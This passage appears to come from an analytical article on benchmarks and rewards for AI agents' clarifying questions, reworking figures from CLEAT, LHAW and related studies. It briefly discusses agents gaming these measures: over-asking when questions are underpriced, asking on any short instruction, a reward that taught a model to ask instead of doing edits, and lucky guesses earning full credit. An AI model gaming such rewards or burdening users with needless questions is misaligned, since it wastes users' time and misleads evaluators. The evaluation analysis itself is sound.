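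The benchmark IN3, introduced in *Tell Me More!* (2024), tests whether agents recognize vague requests, such as one for the best yoga class in "my city". Its test set has 95 vague tasks and only 13 clear ones, so an agent that always asks is 88.0% accurate. In *CLEAT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report 83.95% accuracy for their own method, also called CLEAT. This is the highest of the methods they compared, but lower than the accuracy of an agent that always asks.

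CLEAT is nevertheless much better than that policy at telling the two kinds of task apart. It asked on 85.6% of the vague tasks. Most of the accuracies in the paper correspond to whole numbers of decisions out of 324, so the researchers probably ran this 108-task test set three times. In that case, CLEAT made the right decision in 244 of 285 runs on vague tasks and 28 of 39 runs on clear ones. This gives a balanced accuracy of about 79%, although 13 clear tasks are too few for a precise figure.

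Huang and colleagues also found that methods with similar asking rates on vague tasks can differ substantially in accuracy. Suppose two agents each ask on 76 of the 95 vague tasks. If one also asks on every clear task, its accuracy is 70.4%. If the other asks on no clear tasks, its accuracy is 82.4%.

### Agents that ask on the wrong tasks

Matsnev's own benchmarks consist of 100 online shopping tasks and 100 simulated household tasks. Half of the tasks have details removed, so an instruction might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks a question about one of these, it receives the full instruction.

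Matsnev tested a prompt that makes the agent give two ratings at every step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for its uncertainty about the request. If the uncertainty rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask. This separates hard tasks from unclear ones, which a single confidence rating can't do. Across five models, the prompt's average F1 was 68% on household tasks and 46% on shopping tasks. Two comparison prompts that asked for only one rating scored 39% and 50% on household tasks, and 18% and 21% on shopping tasks.

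These are large improvements, but an agent that always asks would get an F1 score of about 67% on both benchmarks. The new prompt's F1 score is about the same as that on the household tasks and clearly lower on the shopping tasks.

The published percentages imply that, with one of the comparison prompts, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked on 9 of the 50 underspecified shopping tasks and 43 of the 50 complete ones, almost the reverse of what it should have done. With Matsnev's prompt, it asked on 35 of the underspecified tasks and 29 of the complete ones. Perhaps a longer list of requirements is harder to match to a product, and the agent asks because it is stuck. A score that only counted questions would not show whether the agent asked them on underspecified or complete tasks.

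F1 and accuracy can also rank agents differently. On the household tasks with Matsnev's prompt, DeepSeek-v3.2 had a higher F1 than GPT-5.1 (72% against 64%) but a lower accuracy (64% against 76%). DeepSeek asked on 39 of 42 underspecified tasks and 27 of 41 complete ones, while GPT-5.1 asked on 15 of 31 and 1 of 39. The totals imply that some runs were left out. F1 doesn't count the tasks on which an agent correctly stays silent, so it favours the agent that asks more.

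Removing words makes an instruction shorter, so an agent trained on such benchmarks could score well by learning to ask whenever an instruction is short, whether or not information is missing. This is only an inference from how the tasks are built. A designer could guard against it by including short instructions that are complete and long ones that are incomplete.

Scores for the decision to ask also don't measure what the agent does with the answer. On the household tasks, the average F1 rose from 39% with the simplest prompt to 68% with Matsnev's, but the average share of tasks completed fell from 41% to 37%. Most of the fall came from DeepSeek. Matsnev found a smaller decline across all the benchmarks in the study and thinks assessing uncertainty takes up reasoning the agent needs for the task.

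### Running the task with and without the question

CLEAT trains agents in a simulation that can go back to the same point and try both asking and not asking. With a real user, we can see only one of those outcomes.

At a chosen point in a task, CLEAT usually runs five continuations with the same agent and the same hidden user goal. In two of them, the agent carries on as it likes and may still ask questions of its own. In the other three, the program first inserts a question about a particular missing item, such as the user's budget. The estimated value of the question is

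value = average score after the question − average score without it

The agent learns from the scores of the individual runs. A small separate network, the controller, learns to predict the differences between those scores and helps choose which questions to try next. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent continues without asking.

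Under this method, an agent earns nothing on average for asking a perfunctory question or one that reveals something irrelevant, because it would have done equally well without asking. In the paper's example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal a preference but wouldn't help the agent choose, whereas asking when the user has to arrive might.

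The value of a question also depends on the agent. If the agent gets better at working out a missing detail, asking about it becomes less useful, so CLEAT keeps measuring the values throughout training. When Huang and colleagues stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six sets of tasks. Scores were also lower on all six when they used a measure of information gain to choose which questions to try, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

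Each estimate is very noisy. Suppose a question is useless and the agent succeeds half the time with or without it. With two runs that include the question and two that don't, the question will appear to help 31% of the time. The controller can average out such errors over many examples, but a company can't apply the method directly to live conversations, because it can't return to an earlier point in a conversation with a real user and try again.

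CLEAT also sets no penalty for asking a question unless the benchmark specifies one. Without a penalty, the controller will ask any question with a positive predicted value, however small, which may explain some of its needless questions on IN3. The IN3 training score also includes credit for recovering missing details, so it doesn't measure only the finished task.

### Setting the price of a question

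The simplest outcome-based reward is the score for the finished task minus a fixed penalty for each question. Unlike the reward that taught Cursor's model to avoid edits, it gives an agent no credit for asking a question and then not doing the work. It also needs no list of gaps or judge of question quality, but it depends on setting the penalty correctly.

Suppose the reward deducts 0.05 per question, but the actual burden on the user is 0.15. A question that raises the chance of success by 0.10 adds 0.05 to the reward but leaves the user 0.05 worse off. The agent is rewarded for over-asking whenever a question raises the chance of success by between 0.05 and 0.15.

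These questions can cancel the whole benefit of the good ones. Suppose an agent could ask four questions that would raise its chance of success by 0.30, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, and that answering each one is as bad for the user as a 0.15 drop in that chance. At a price of 0.05 per question, the agent asks all four, and the burden on the user cancels the total gain of 0.60. If it had asked only the first, the user would have been 0.15 better off. If the price is too high, such as 0.35, the agent asks nothing and guesses.

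We can apply this to experimental figures from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three agent benchmarks to produce 285 underspecified variants. A simulated user answered questions about the removed details and told the agent to use its judgment on everything else. In one test, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also briefly described the user as waiting to answer, working but available, or very busy.

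The table shows the number of questions in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. The gain is the increase in average score, where 1 is perfect, over runs in which the agent couldn't ask. The last three columns subtract a price for each question, which Pu and colleagues didn't do.

| User in the prompt | Questions | Gain | Net gain at 0.05 | Net gain at 0.15 | Net gain at 0.35 |
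|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 0.256 | 0.212 | 0.123 | −0.054 |
| Available | 241 | 0.238 | 0.198 | 0.118 | −0.043 |
| No description | 186 | 0.233 | 0.202 | 0.140 | 0.016 |
| Very busy | 124 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.105 | 0.022 |

Each price favours a different prompt. A company that assumed a price of 0.05 would choose the prompt that produces the most questions, even if the real price for its users was 0.15 and they would have been better off with no description. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern is plausible because the 80 extra questions from an agent that thinks the user is waiting add only 0.023 to the average score.

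Pu and colleagues avoid choosing a price per question by dividing the gain in success rate from asking by the number of questions. This works well for comparing agents with the same gain. On MCP-Atlas, asking raised the success rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 points each, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. The ratio is a poor target because an agent can raise it by asking only the questions it is most sure will help. Gemini 3 Pro had the best ratio on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, but asking raised its success rate by only 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.1 points, but its ratio was one third of Gemini 3 Pro's.

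A designer can also set a budget, such as three questions per task. Questions then carry no penalty until the budget runs out, so the agent has no reason to save any. In the example with four questions, it would ask the best three, for a gain of 0.52 and a burden on the user of 0.45. A budget prevents the most excessive questioning, but an agent can still ask three useless questions on a task that needs none.

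Some benchmarks instead limit the total number of turns, so each question leaves one fewer turn for the work. This penalizes questions, but the size of the penalty depends on how long the task is rather than how busy the user is.

### Lucky guesses and helpful users

Even with the right question price, a task score gives full credit for a lucky guess. In the rollback example, an agent that guesses the right release and completes the rollback scores 1, while an agent that asks first and completes it scores 0.95 if each question deducts 0.05. Over many tasks, the agent that asks still has a higher average score, because the agent that guesses is sometimes wrong.

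This only works if the training tasks are as unpredictable as real requests. Suppose 95% of the rollbacks in training involve the live servers. Guessing "live" then earns 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 on average, compared with 0.75 for asking, so the agent learns to guess. If only 75% of real requests mean the live servers, it will roll back the wrong release a quarter of the time.

Pass@3 makes guessing look even better, because one success in three attempts is enough. If guessing succeeds 60% of the time and asking 80%, and the attempts are independent, their pass@3 scores are 93.6% and 99.2%. The advantage of asking shrinks from 20 points to less than 6, even though a user whose servers are at stake gets only one attempt.

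LHAW classes a task variant as outcome-critical if agents failed every trial without the missing information. On the outcome-critical software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless had a pass@3 of 45% when it couldn't ask and 48% when it could. GPT-5.2's pass@3 rose from 0% to 71%. Sonnet may have worked out the missing details from the code or guessed them, and the score doesn't show which.

Outcome scores also overvalue asking when the simulated user gives better answers than a real one would. LHAW's simulated user, for example, can correctly answer any question about the removed details. In the rollback example, asking was worth 0.15 with an engineer who always knew the answer but only 0.01 with a more realistic one. Even with the right question price, training with the first engineer would therefore teach the agent to ask in many cases where a real user's answer wouldn't justify the interruption.

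### Prompts that hint at missing information

An agent may ask because it noticed a gap or because its prompt suggested there would be one. All three of LHAW's user descriptions contain such a hint. The one for the available user tells the agent to ask if it is missing necessary information. Matsnev's comparison prompts for the shopping and household tasks also tell agents to seek clarification when the goal is ambiguous. Scores from these prompts may not predict what agents do when nobody mentions missing information.

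A hint can greatly change how many questions an agent asks. Adding one description more than doubled or halved the number Sonnet asked, depending on the comparison, and stricter instructions had an even greater effect on Codex in HiL-Dynamics.

Asking rates also vary between studies of the same models. On underspecified TheAgentCompany tasks, Pu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, used a selection of LHAW's tasks from the same benchmark and found rates of 52%, 23% and 0%, respectively. The studies used different sets of tasks and may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt, but it does show that a model's asking rate depends on the setup.

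An evaluator can distinguish noticing gaps from following a hint by running complete and underspecified tasks with and without the hint. If the hint raises the asking rate equally on both kinds of task, it has only made the agent more willing to ask. If it raises the rate mainly on underspecified tasks, it has helped the agent notice gaps.

LHAW has no complete tasks in its final set, but its *benign* variants are close to complete, because agents reliably worked out the missing detail in trial runs. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 74% of runs on outcome-critical variants and 58% of runs on benign ones. If we count every question on a benign variant as needless, its balanced accuracy is 58%, not much better than the 50% it would get by always asking. When told to plan before acting, it asked in 77% of outcome-critical runs and 88% of benign runs, which puts its balanced accuracy below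 50%. These figures are rough because there were only 15 benign variants, but they suggest that the extra questions came mostly on tasks that didn't need them.

### When an answer still helps

An agent can also ask the right question too late, after it has built on a wrong assumption. To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues removed the agent's ability to ask and gave it the missing information 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through the expected length of the task. The message was written like an afterthought from the user, for example that the file should be in a different format. They tested this on 84 of LHAW's variants with up to four models.

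These are the pass@3 scores for two kinds of missing information: the goal (what the agent should produce) and the input (which data or files it should use).

| Answer arrives | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| At 10% | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| At 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
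| At 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| At 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| At 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal was very valuable at the start but had lost most of its value 30% of the way through the task. Information about the input lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong goal affects everything the agent does, while a wrong file affects only the steps that use it.

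The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90% of the way through still beat no answer for both kinds of information, and the same was true of missing constraints, such as a limit or a required method. On MCP-Atlas, late information about the input did worse than none, but the difference amounts to about two of only 28 combinations of task and model. On TheAgentCompany, where agents rarely succeeded even with full instructions, timing made no clear difference.

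Gulati and colleagues then let three models ask freely in 300 sessions. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time, but these sessions used TheAgentCompany tasks, while the evidence for an early deadline comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. They also call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier because it asked in 52% of sessions, but every session had something missing, so that rate can't show that it asks too often.

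Early answers are valuable, but an agent shouldn't necessarily ask all its questions at the start, because it may not yet know what is missing. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, exploring raised the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 found from 11% to 61%. In the SWE-Bench Pro figures for missing inputs, an answer at 10% raises success by 37 points and an answer at 30% by 29 points. The tasks and models differ, but if we treat the HiL-Bench shares as the agent's chances of asking the right question at those two points, the expected gains are about 4 points for asking at the start and 18 points for asking after exploring.

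Gulati and colleagues recommend checking the goal within the first few actions and asking about inputs in the first half of the task. This is sensible when the request is visibly vague about the goal. But a reward that gave extra credit for early questions would encourage the agent to open every task with a perfunctory one. Scoring the finished task and subtracting a penalty for each question already favours good timing, because a question whose answer arrives too late to change the result incurs the penalty without improving the task score.
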